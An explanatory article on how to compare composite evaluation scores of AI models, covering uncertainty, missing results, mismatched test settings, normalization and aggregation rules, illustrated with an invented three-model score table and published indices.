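# Comparing composite evaluation scores of AI models under measurement uncertainty

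## What a composite score is and what ranking two of them requires

A composite score is one number that combines an AI model's results on several tests. Companies, independent testers and government institutes publish such scores because current models do many things, and one number makes it easier to compare how capable or dangerous two models are than dozens of separate results would. Economists have long built indices this way, such as the Human Development Index. Ranking AI models is difficult because they have often not been given the same tests, and even when they have, a gap of a few points may be no bigger than chance would produce.

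Three kinds of composite score are common. A weighted average multiplies each result by a chosen weight and adds up the products. The Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations this way, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A latent capability model is a statistical model that estimates each AI model's capability and each test's difficulty on one scale. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Risk scores differ from the other two more in what they measure than in how they are calculated. The Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* averages six tests of hazardous behavior on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Other risk scores combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity.

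### The basic terms and an invented example

A *task* is a benchmark or other test set that yields one score per model. An *item* is a single question or assignment within a task. For example, SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, is a task, and each problem is an item.

This example uses four invented tasks of 100 items each, ranging from easy (T1) to very hard (T4), and three invented models. Each score is the percentage of items a model answered correctly.

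| Model | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 40 | no result | 66.7 |
| B | no result | 75 | 45 | 20 | 46.7 |
| C | 85 | 72 | 42 | 15 | 53.5 |

A *model-task pair* is one model's result on one task, shown in a single cell of the table, such as A's 70 on T2. The last column holds the simplest composite score, an average of the model's available results.

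Real score tables usually have a larger share of empty cells than two in twelve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits a latent capability model to scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A full table of that size would have 6,802 cells, but only 1,324 of them, under a fifth, had scores, even after every model with three or fewer results was left out. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) attributes such gaps to tests that are too large or expensive to run, incomplete or private data sets, and niche material that needs specialist knowledge to process.

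The *target quantity* of a score is whatever the score is meant to estimate. A's 70 on T2 could describe how A does on those particular 100 items, or it could estimate how A would do on all items of that kind. In its *New Report* (February 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". People who quote a benchmark score usually care about generalized accuracy, though they seldom specify which they mean.

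The choice changes how uncertain the score is. If the target is accuracy on all items like those in T2, the 100 items are only a sample, and a different 100 would have given A a somewhat different result. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would have with unlimited data. For items marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of items. For A on T2, that is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Some uncertainty remains even if the target is accuracy on these 100 items alone, because a model can answer the same question differently on two runs. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* attributes this variation to how the model samples its output, the hardware and the test environment, among other things.

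A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so the interval for A's score on T2 is 61 to 79. The 95% describes the method. If testers repeatedly drew fresh sets of 100 items and built an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* explains that the true value is fixed and the interval varies from sample to sample. It is therefore a mistake to say, as most people do, that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between 61 and 79.

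The everyday reading is correct for a *credible interval*, which contains the true value with a stated probability, given a Bayesian model and its assumptions. A Bayesian model starts with assumptions about which values are plausible and updates them with data. If every accuracy from 0 to 100 is initially equally plausible, A's 70 correct answers give a 95% credible interval of roughly 60 to 78. This nearly matches the confidence interval, but the two can differ more when there are few items or strong starting assumptions. Publishers also use different percentages. Epoch AI's *Methodology* specifies 90% credible intervals for the ECI, which are narrower than 95% intervals from the same data would be, so readers can't compare error bars from two indices by eye.

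### How the averages go wrong

A's average is 20 points higher than B's, but B scored higher on both tasks they share, T2 (75 to 70) and T3 (45 to 40). C's average is also higher than B's (53.5 to 46.7), but B scored higher on all three tasks they share.

A leads B because A took the easy task, T1, where B took the very hard one, T4. Model C, which took every task, averages 66.3 on A's three tasks and 43.0 on B's three. That 23-point difference, which comes only from swapping T1 for T4, is larger than the gap between A and B.

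Averaging over different sets of benchmarks can also put a real model behind one it never trailed. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro against several American ones. CAISI (2026) lists nine benchmark results for DeepSeek but only eight for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, whose run on the abstract-reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 had technical problems. The available scores average 72.8 for GPT-5.4 mini and 72.1 for DeepSeek. On the eight benchmarks they share, DeepSeek won six and tied two, though one tie rests on a DeepSeek score that CAISI estimated from a subset of the items. DeepSeek's average is lower only because it includes its 46% on ARC-AGI-2. CAISI ranked the models with a latent capability model rather than plain averages, and its estimates were 800 for DeepSeek and 749 for GPT-5.4 mini.

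### Four conditions for a ranking

Ranking one composite above another requires:

1. a common target quantity;
2. comparable tests;
3. a defensible aggregation rule, meaning the formula that turns task scores into a composite score or a ranking;
4. a difference larger than its uncertainty.

The common target is the easiest of these to take for granted. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a leaderboard ranking is implicitly a claim that the composite reflects some underlying capability and that differences in the score correspond to differences in that capability. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) argues that treating a benchmark score as evidence of capability already assumes a theory of what capability is and how it shows up in a test. Even the choice between NIST's two kinds of accuracy can decide a ranking, since two models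 may differ significantly (by more than chance would readily explain) in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Two composite scores can share a name and a method but measure different things. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the ECI, and its results differ from Epoch's. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation for the difference. His best guess is that Anthropic's version includes more coding and more tasks that a model carries out on its own over many steps, while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics. If he is right, a model's score could rise faster on one index than on the other even if neither index is in error.

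An evaluator can compare A and B even if they did not take identical tests, either through the tasks they share or through C. Discarding every task that some models did not take would remove T1 and T4, half the evidence here, and Himmi and colleagues warn that discarding data or ignoring tasks can bias the result. Tasks with the same name may also be run differently. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in the instructions, the software around the model and the amount of text the model may process. A gap between a score in CAISI's table and one in a developer's own report may therefore be due entirely to how the test was run.

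The aggregation rule needs to be justified even when no scores are missing. Models A and C, for example, both took T1, T2 and T3. With equal weights, A leads 66.7 to 66.3. If T1 counts half as much as each of the other two, perhaps because it is now easy for most models, C leads 62.6 to 62.0. Neither weighting is wrong, so someone who picked the weights after seeing the scores could choose the winner. The purpose of the ranking therefore has to justify the weights.

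Measurement uncertainty weakens the case for either model. B leads by an average of 5 points on the shared tasks. If the errors in the four scores are independent, the standard error of that lead is about 4.7 points and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +14. The data therefore do not establish that B is better, only that A's 20-point lead in the averages is no reason to think A is. A *paired comparison*, which uses the two models' differences on the same items, might narrow the interval, but it needs item-level results that the table does not contain. CAISI's comparison is similarly close. Its 95% intervals are ±28 for DeepSeek and ±46 for GPT-5.4 mini, so if those errors are independent, the 51-point gap has a margin of about ±54.

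### What depends on the answer

The most common use of a ranking is choosing a model. In Miller's illustration, a buyer is comparing two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, for a job that involves coding and mathematics. Dreadnought wins two of three tests by about 3 points each, and Galleon wins the third by 2.5. A buyer who counts wins or averages the three scores picks Dreadnought. Yet the only difference that can be distinguished from chance is Galleon's lead on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions, which has a 95% interval of 1.2 to 3.8 points. One of Dreadnought's wins comes from a coding test with only 164 questions, where the interval runs from a 7.2-point lead for Dreadnought to a 1-point lead for Galleon. Winning two of the three tests is therefore weak evidence for choosing Dreadnought, though it may still be the better choice if the job depends more on coding than on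 mathematics.

People who track progress use composites because the best models score near 100% on a single benchmark within months or a few years, after which it no longer distinguishes between them. When a composite is used to date a model's capability, small errors in the score become errors in time. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of one another. At that pace, an error of 0.2 units misdates a model by more than four months. The choice of benchmarks can shift the date further. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On the suite that CAISI had committed to in advance, it performed like GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

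A bad comparison could do the most damage when a safety threshold depends on it. Suppose a policy required extra safeguards for any model that averages 50 or more on whichever of tasks T1 to T4 it has results for. A would need the safeguards and B would not, although B did better on every task that both took. A developer could also avoid the safeguards by skipping the easy task.

Composite scores have been used in real safety assessments. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for automated AI research, which hugobowne's *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)* summarizes as compressing two years of progress into one. When Anthropic assessed its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it checked whether its internal ECI trend had steepened. hugobowne's *Autonomy Threat Models* reports estimates from 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier slope. Two years of progress in one corresponds to a ratio of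 2, so the lowest estimate is just short of that pace and the highest is more than twice it. Anthropic attributed the change to advances by human researchers, based on evidence from outside the index.

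## Checking whether the models were tested on comparable tasks

An evaluator can check comparability before calculating anything, using only the table of scores and a record of the settings behind each score. The evaluator first identifies the tasks the models share, then checks whether shared tasks connect all the models, and finally compares the settings, which takes the most work.

### Shared tasks and connections

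In the invented table, A and B share two tasks, T2 and T3, and C shares three with each of them. Two models can also be tested on the same task but on different samples of its items. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) measures this overlap as the number of items both models answered, divided by the number that one of them answered. The ratio is close to 1 on carefully curated leaderboards and close to 0 in evaluations of deployed systems. A low ratio rules out a paired comparison, but the models' scores can still be compared if both samples are random.

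A model that has a score for a task may not have been tested on every problem in it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-Bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with the test infrastructure. The other 23 problems are worth 4.6 points of the full score, nearly as much as B's 5-point lead over A on each shared task.

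Models that share no task may still be comparable through other models. Suppose A had taken only T1 and B only T4. C took both, so its scores of 85 and 15 give some idea of how much harder T4 is. Without C, nobody could tell whether A's 90 on T1 was a better result than B's 20 on T4. A simple sketch can show this problem, with a dot for each model and a line between any two that share a task. If the dots fall into separate groups with no lines between them, the data can be used to rank models within a group but not across groups.

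Some methods need more than a connected sketch. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2025) turns test results into wins and losses and uses them to estimate each model's strength. This method can recover the strengths only if, roughly, a chain of wins leads from any model to any other. If each task counts as one contest, B never loses in the invented table, so no chain leads to B and the results put no upper limit on its lead. Comparing item by item would probably solve this, because B is likely to have missed some items that A or C got right.

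### Matching the test settings

A single setting, such as reasoning effort, can change a model's composite score substantially. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 57 on the Intelligence Index at maximum reasoning effort, 52 at medium and 43 at low, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. A rival with a score of 50 would rank below it at maximum or medium effort but above it at low effort.

Task versions can differ by much more. Owen (2026), in *Grok 4.6 Scores 26% and 88% on the Same Benchmark Line*, found two scores in circulation for xAI's Grok 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. They were 26.0% on version 3.0 and about 88% on version 2.1. Version 4.0 recalibrated the limits on time and computing resources, repaired faulty items and removed those that had become too easy. Fewer timeouts raise a model's score and the loss of easy items lowers it, so no simple correction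 converts a 3.0 score into a 4.0 score.

Prompts seem to matter less than they once did, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI compared four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and found that each worded its instructions differently. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and levels of randomness on one open model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce with so few questions.

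Tools are a bigger concern. A model that works through many steps needs a *scaffold*, or harness, the software that gives it tools and controls when it stops. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changed results on SWE-Bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Other studies found smaller effects. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 items and found that the same model's score differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, or at most about four items. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organizing scattered information, found that scores for seven of nine models differed by at most 2.3 points across scaffolds. The largest difference was 5.3 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points. On a test like that, the scaffold could change the order of models with similar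 scores but wouldn't move the weakest model to the top.

The computing resources available during a test can also affect the score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six resource levels, with the same scaffold and items. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than with strict limits. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes and the score hardly changed. Beyond that, the model could succeed with approaches that had previously needed too much memory, so the test no longer measured quite the same thing. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points until the settings are documented and matched.

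An evaluator also needs to check how many attempts each model had at each item. Suppose A, which scored 40% on T3 with one attempt per item, is instead allowed five and gets credit if any answer is right. If A has an independent 40% chance of solving each item on every attempt, its expected score rises to 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. If it always solves the same 40 items and always fails the rest, its score stays at 40%. The single-attempt score alone doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, so an evaluator can't use it to work out the five-attempt score.

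Budgets, the limits on how much text a model may process or produce, affect some models more than others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens (words or pieces of words). They also let the models submit repeated answers, and in some runs told them whether each answer was correct. Larger budgets raised scores substantially on several tests, including tests of cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, and newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. A small fixed budget can therefore hide part of the difference between an old model and a new one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budgets, across a wide range of budgets.

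A tight token limit can even reverse a ranking. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four open models on grade-school mathematics problems. With 256 tokens per answer, LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6%. With 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B came first with about 95%. Both limits are far below the millions of tokens that McFadyen and colleagues allowed, so this is better evidence that reversals can happen than of how often they happen on current leaderboards.

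Testing two models at the same settings can still favor one of them, because models benefit unequally from a given setting. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, turning on reasoning added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4, which shifted the gap between them by 10.6 points in GPT-5.4's favor. The evaluator therefore has to choose settings that suit the target quantity. A buyer who will run a model at low effort should compare low-effort scores, while someone assessing the most harm a model could do needs results at a high budget.

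All this depends on developers publishing their settings, but Marie (2026) complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that they often disclose very little about scaffolds, prompts or tools. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the details that should accompany a score, including the token budget, the answer-extraction rule, the prompt, the exact model version and the part of the task the score covers.

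The strictest response to a mismatch is to treat the two results as coming from different tasks. If A and B took T3 with different budgets, for example, they would share only T2. Rerunning the models under the same conditions keeps more of the evidence but takes more compute. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reran 11 models with a common token limit. Ten models' scores changed by at most 4.2 points, some up and some down, and the other model's score rose by 10.6.

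### Why scores are missing

Many scores are missing because evaluations are expensive to run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of running nine models on nine benchmarks for one leaderboard at $40,000. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) gathered public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and found them for only 7.6% of the model-benchmark pairs. Popular models on popular benchmarks were over-represented, and newer models often had results on different benchmarks from older ones.

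How a missing score affects a model's average depends on why the score is missing. Model C was tested on all four tasks and averages 53.5, so removing some of its results shows how each kind of missing score changes the average.

*Missing by chance.* If C loses one score at random, its average becomes 43.0, 47.3, 57.3 or 66.3, depending on which task is missing. Those four numbers average 53.5, so random gaps don't raise or lower C's average in the long run. But an evaluator usually has only one table, and in it a single missing score moves C's average by 4 to 13 points.

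A score may be missing because it was bad. If C's developer always withholds the lowest score, the average is 66.3, which is 12.8 points too high. Adding more tasks won't remove this bias if the developer keeps withholding the worst results. Publishing only the best of several model variants has a similar effect. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores it collects for the ECI. It tries to limit the bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results.

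*Missing because the model failed to answer.* Suppose C gave no answer to 40 of the 100 items in T4 and got 15 of the other 60 right. Its score is 15% if blanks count as wrong and 25% if they are left out, which moves its four-task average from 53.5 to 56.0. Leaving blanks out usually inflates the score of a model that gives up on hard items. Counting them as wrong can make the score unfairly low, since a blank may come from a broken connection. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, read 6,390 records of its own tests for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found refusals and faults in tool use. Neither necessarily means that a model lacks the ability being tested.

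The way unanswered items are counted can change which model ranks first. On 500 competition mathematics problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens, Guedes de Souza and Panisson found that GPT-OSS 20B led when unfinished answers counted as wrong. On the problems that all four models finished, Qwen-3 32B led. The first result is probably more relevant to a buyer with a strict limit on cost or time. The second is closer to a measure of reasoning ability, but it covers only problems that every model finished, which tend to be easier.

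Evaluators can look for signs that missing results are not random. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found incomplete results for 181 of 4,576 models on a public leaderboard. Kearns found no relationship between the missing results and a model's size, publication date or overall performance, and so dropped those models. Dropping them was reasonable with only 4% of models affected, but the check can't detect a cause that isn't reflected in the recorded data.

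Even when the overall share of missing results is low, they can also be concentrated in a few models. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks 18 models by how repetitive their writing is, lacked only 1.15% of its outputs, but all the missing outputs came from three models. One of these models lacked 77 of its 270 workplace-chat outputs. Rescoring with only the scenarios that every model had completed moved seven models in the middle of the ranking. Each stayed within its published rank interval, the range of ranks it could hold given the uncertainty in the scores, so the missing outputs mattered little in this case.

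### Three remedies on the invented data

When a model has no score on a task, the best remedy is to run the test. If that isn't possible, an evaluator can compare the models only on the tasks they share, calculate the highest and lowest averages the missing scores would allow, or narrow that range with an assumption about those scores.

| Remedy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average only the tasks all three took (T2 and T3) | 55 | 60 | 57 |
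| Allow anything from 0 to 100 in an empty cell | 50 to 75 | 35 to 60 | 53.5 |
| Also assume that no model does better on a harder task | 50 to 60 | 53.75 to 60 | 53.5 |

**Comparing only the shared tasks** puts B first, 5 points ahead of A, and requires no guess about the missing scores. But it discards the evidence from T1 and T4, and the average now measures performance on two tasks of middling difficulty, which may not be the quantity of interest.

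The amount of data discarded grows quickly with the number of models and tasks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos reduced their public data to the 84 models and 133 benchmarks with the most results. Even in this subset, at most 42 models had scores on all of the same four benchmarks, and at most seven had scores on all of the same ten.

**Bounding the missing scores.** A's three scores add up to 200, so its four-task average would be between 50, with a zero on T4, and 75, with a perfect score. B's three scores add up to 140, so its average would be between 35 and 60. These ranges overlap, so they don't determine which model has the higher average. B would lead only if its score on T1 exceeded A's score on T4 by more than 60 points. A gap that large can't be ruled out, since C's scores on those two tasks are 70 points apart.

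Bounding assumes only that scores run from 0 to 100, so it gives wide ranges. Each empty cell widens a model's range by 100 points divided by the number of tasks, or 25 points here. In the reduced table of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, where 23.3% of the cells have scores, the range on percentage scores would average about 77 points per model. The ranges also leave out the sampling error in the existing scores and don't show which values inside them are more likely, so they are not confidence intervals.

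**Assuming that harder tasks bring lower scores.** Under this assumption, A scores no higher on T4 than its 40 on T3, so its average can't exceed 60. B scores no lower on T1 than its 75 on T2, so its average is at least 53.75. The ranges are much narrower, but A could still be anywhere from 10 points behind B to 6.25 ahead. B is now above C by at least a quarter of a point, although sampling error could easily reverse a gap that small.

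The assumption may be false, however. Every score in the invented table fits it, but real models have specialties. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that, apart from general capability, models differed mainly in whether they were relatively better at coding and long documents or at competition mathematics and web research. A task that is harder for most models may therefore be easier for a specialist. The only direct way to check the assumption for A is to run A on T4, which could also settle the ranking. If A scored 10, for example, its average would be 52.5, below the lowest average B could have under the assumption.

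### How published rankings handle incomplete tables

Published rankings often compare two models only on tasks where both have results. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) treats each task as a voter choosing between two models and skips it if either score is missing. On the invented data, B beats A by two tasks to none, B beats C by three to none, and C beats A by two to one, so the order is B, C, A. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) also doesn't fill in missing scores. Its index covers 288 models and 452 benchmarks and updates a model's rating after each comparison with another model scored on the same benchmark.

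Skipping missing scores can produce a high ranking from results on only some of the tasks. Rofin and colleagues applied their rules to VALUE, a set of 11 video-and-language tasks, six of which also had human results. Humans came first overall under three of the rules. They had beaten every model in head-to-head comparisons, but those comparisons excluded the other five tasks.

Another approach is to predict the missing scores from patterns in the rest of the table, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos do. Their method is related to the statistical models that place different tests on one scale. They hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. An error of that size would matter when two models are as close as A and B. The hidden scores had all been published, so the method could do worse on results that developers chose not to publish.

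In ONEBench, Ghosh and colleagues deleted growing shares of the results from four leaderboards and found that the rankings stayed stable with up to 95% missing. Rofin and colleagues ran a similar test and found that one of their rules, which ranks models by how many others they beat, was more stable than averaging on two of three benchmarks. Both studies deleted results at random, so they are good evidence that such methods work when results are missing by chance, but they don't show that the methods work when results are published selectively.

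Comparing models only on shared tasks removes one advantage of selective publication. C's developer would gain nothing against B by withholding T4, because B would still score higher on T2 and T3. But a developer can still gain by withholding tasks on which a rival scores higher, whether they are hard or easy. If A's developer published only T1, A would beat C by one task to none, although C scored higher on two of the three tasks that both models took.

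## Choosing how to combine task scores

Halving the weight of T1 put C ahead of A on the three tasks that both took. Changing the aggregation rule can do the same, since the plain average puts A slightly ahead but several other common rules put C first. Rankings of countries by competitiveness or innovation have the same problem, and Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2008) wrote a handbook of technical guidelines for building them. Before applying any rule, the evaluator has to decide whether a point on one task is worth as much as a point on another.

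### Putting the tasks on one scale

A score of 40% is a real achievement on a test with open answers. On a test with four options per question it is less impressive, because blind guessing earns 25%. The usual correction for guessing is

corrected score = (p − g) / (1 − g),

where p is the share of correct answers and g is the share that guessing would earn. It gives 0 to a model that does no better than chance and 1 to a perfect one. If T3 has four options per question, A's 40 becomes 20.

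The correction can change a ranking. Suppose T2 and T3 have four options per question and T1 has open answers. A's scores become 90, 60 and 20, which average 56.7. C's become 85, 62.7 and 22.7, which average 56.8. C now leads because the correction multiplies every gap on a four-option task by 4/3. C's advantages on T2 and T3 add up to 4 points before the correction and 5.3 after it, which is more than A's 5-point advantage on T1. The formula assumes that a model picks at random whenever it doesn't know the answer. A model that can rule out two of the four options gains more from guessing than the formula subtracts.

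Other kinds of normalization (converting scores to a common scale) use the results of the other models. *Min-max scaling* gives the worst model on a task 0 and the best 100, using (x − min) / (max − min) × 100. A *z-score* is (x − mean) / SD, where SD is the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the models' scores. Both methods can combine tasks measured in different units, such as percentages and minutes. But adding or removing a model can change the other models' normalized scores, and can reverse the overall order of two models whose own results haven't changed.

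| Average over T1, T2 and T3 | A | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max, only A and C in the pool | 33.3 | 66.7 | C |
| Min-max, B added | 33.3 | 26.7 | A |
| z-scores, only A and C in the pool | −0.33 | 0.33 | C |
| z-scores, B added | −0.42 | −0.44 | A |

B has no result on T1, so adding it affects only T2 and T3. With only A and C in the pool, min-max scaling turns each of C's 2-point leads over A into a lead of 100. Once B sets the maximum on both tasks, each lead shrinks to 40, while A's 5-point lead on T1 still counts as 100. The ranking in the last row is so close that it depends on which version of the standard deviation the evaluator uses. The version used in the table divides by the number of models. Dividing by one less, as some software does by default, leaves C in front.

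Fixing the endpoints in advance avoids this problem. The Intelligence Index needs such a scale for AA-Briefcase, which tests models on long business assignments and gives each an Elo rating. This rating summarizes how often a model beats its rivals in head-to-head comparisons. According to Raschka (2026), the index converts the rating with (Elo − 500) / 2000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The top rating at the launch of version 5, 1812 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, becomes 65.6 on a scale of 100. An Elo rating also depends on the opponents, so Artificial Analysis freezes the ratings used in the total.

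The 2,000 in that formula affects how much an Elo lead on AA-Briefcase adds to the index, just as the task's published 15% weight does. A 100-point Elo lead adds 5 points to the task score and, at that weight, 0.75 points to the index. If the scale covered 1,000 Elo points instead, the same lead would add 1.5 points to the index, with the published weight still at 15%.

### Means, ranks and wins

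In the formulas for the four most common rules, s is a model's score on a task, r is its rank on that task, w is the task's weight and n is the number of tasks. The weights add up to 1, and here each is one third.

| Rule | Formula | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ | 66.7 | 66.3 |
| Geometric mean | s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| Average rank (lower is better) | (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n | 1.67 | 1.33 |
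| Share of pairwise wins | wins / comparisons | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The arithmetic and geometric means can rank the same two models differently, even on only two tasks. Suppose an evaluator runs A on T4, gets a score of 12, and compares A and C on just the easiest and hardest tasks. A scores 90 and 12, and C scores 85 and 15. A has the higher arithmetic mean, 51 to 50, but C has the higher geometric mean, √(85 × 15) = 35.7 to √(90 × 12) = 32.9.

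In the arithmetic mean, A's 5-point lead on T1 counts for more than C's 3-point lead on T4. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so C's lead counts for more there, because C's 15 is 25% higher than A's 12 while A's 90 is 6% higher than C's 85.

Both means let strength on one task offset weakness on another, but at different rates. If C's score on T4 fell from 15 to 14, its score on T1 would have to rise from 85 to 86 to restore its arithmetic mean, but to 91 to restore its geometric mean. The geometric mean therefore favors models with even results. Raschka lists Mistral Large 4's scores in the four categories of the Intelligence Index as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. Their arithmetic mean is about 26, which matches the model's official total, but their geometric mean is 23.7. A model with 25 in every category would rank below Large 4 by arithmetic mean but above it by geometric mean.

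The right mean depends on the target quantity. If a buyer's work consists of separate jobs, and the weights match the share of each kind of job, the arithmetic mean estimates the share of jobs the model will complete. Suppose instead that every job has one step like the items in T1 and another like those in T4, and that both must succeed. If the steps are independent, A finishes 0.90 × 0.12 = 10.8% of the jobs and C finishes 12.8%. The geometric mean ranks models in the same order as this product, so it suits work in which one failed step makes the whole job fail.

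The geometric mean works poorly when scores are near or below zero. A single zero makes the composite zero, and a model that does worse than chance on a guess-corrected task has a negative score, for which the formula doesn't work. Small changes in very low scores also have a large effect. Going from 2% to 4% on one task raises the geometric mean as much as going from 40% to 80%. On a 70-item task such as Terminal-Bench-Science, that rise could come from solving one or two more items. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that most of the open-weight models it tested scored under 10% on that task.

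The geometric mean has a technical advantage when an evaluator reports scores as multiples of a reference model's score, because the choice of reference doesn't affect how the models compare. Suppose one model scores 80 and 10 on two tasks and another scores 40 and 20. With the first model as the reference, the second has ratios of 0.5 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so the second model looks 25% better. With the second as the reference, the first looks 25% better. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 in both cases, so the models tie.

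Average rank and the share of pairwise wins ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so the tasks do not need a common scale. But a task on which every model scores between 98% and 99% affects the ranking as much as one on which scores run from 10% to 60%, even though the order on the first task may be mostly chance. Both methods let a first place on one task make up for a last place on another. On a complete table without ties, they produce the same order, because a model ranked r-th among m models on a task has beaten m − r of them.

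### Why a task's weight is not its influence

With an arithmetic mean, a task's effect on the gap between two models is its weight multiplied by the difference between their scores. A task on which models barely differ therefore has little effect on the ranking, even if its weight is large. For example, a task with a 25% weight on which every model scores between 97 and 99 can add at most half a point to the gap between two models, while a task with a 10% weight and scores from 20 to 60 can add up to four points.

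The Intelligence Index is a good example of this because its weights are public. Version 5.0, launched on October 27, 2026, has nine evaluations in four categories worth 25% each. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* shows a later version, 5.0.1, with the same evaluations. The weights and item counts below are for 5.0.

| Category | Evaluation | Items | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long business assignments) | 91 | 15% |
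| | AutomationBench-AA (office software workflows) | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software projects) | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics research problems) | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual recall) | 3,000 | 15% |
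| | HLE-Diamond (expert-level questions) | 1,000 | 10% |

The 15% for AA-Omniscience consists of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding made-up answers.

FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science each have a weight of 15% in the index but can have very different effects. Claude Opus 5.5, the leader at launch, scored 46% on FrontierCode and 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and 13%. Opus 5.5 leads V4.1 Flash by 26 points on the index. FrontierCode contributes 2.7 of those points, about a tenth, and Terminal-Bench-Science contributes 6.9, more than a quarter.

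For a whole pool of models, an evaluator can calculate each task's share of the spread in composite scores:

influence = w × Cov(s, S) / Var(S).

Here S is the composite score, Var(S) is its variance across the models, and Cov(s, S) is the covariance between the task score and the composite. The covariance is large when models that do well on the task also do well overall. The shares add up to 1. A task can have a negative share if the models that do best on it tend to do badly on the other tasks.

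A task's influence also changes as models improve. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from version 4.2 in September because it was saturated, meaning the best models had nearly reached the top of the scale. A saturated task adds almost the same amount to every model's score, and it shrinks the gaps between scores by taking up weight that could go to a task that still separates the models.

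Removing easy items has the opposite effect. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, but the index omits the 30 that seven leading models solved on all five attempts. If two models both solve those 30 every time, the gap between them on the remaining 40 is 1.75 times their gap on the full set. CritPt would therefore have more influence on the order of those two models even if its weight stayed at 10%.

The weights of individual items vary even more. One CritPt physics problem is worth a quarter of a point on the index, about 75 times as much as a question in the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57 overall, a lead equal to four CritPt problems. This is one reason the index's sampling error matters.

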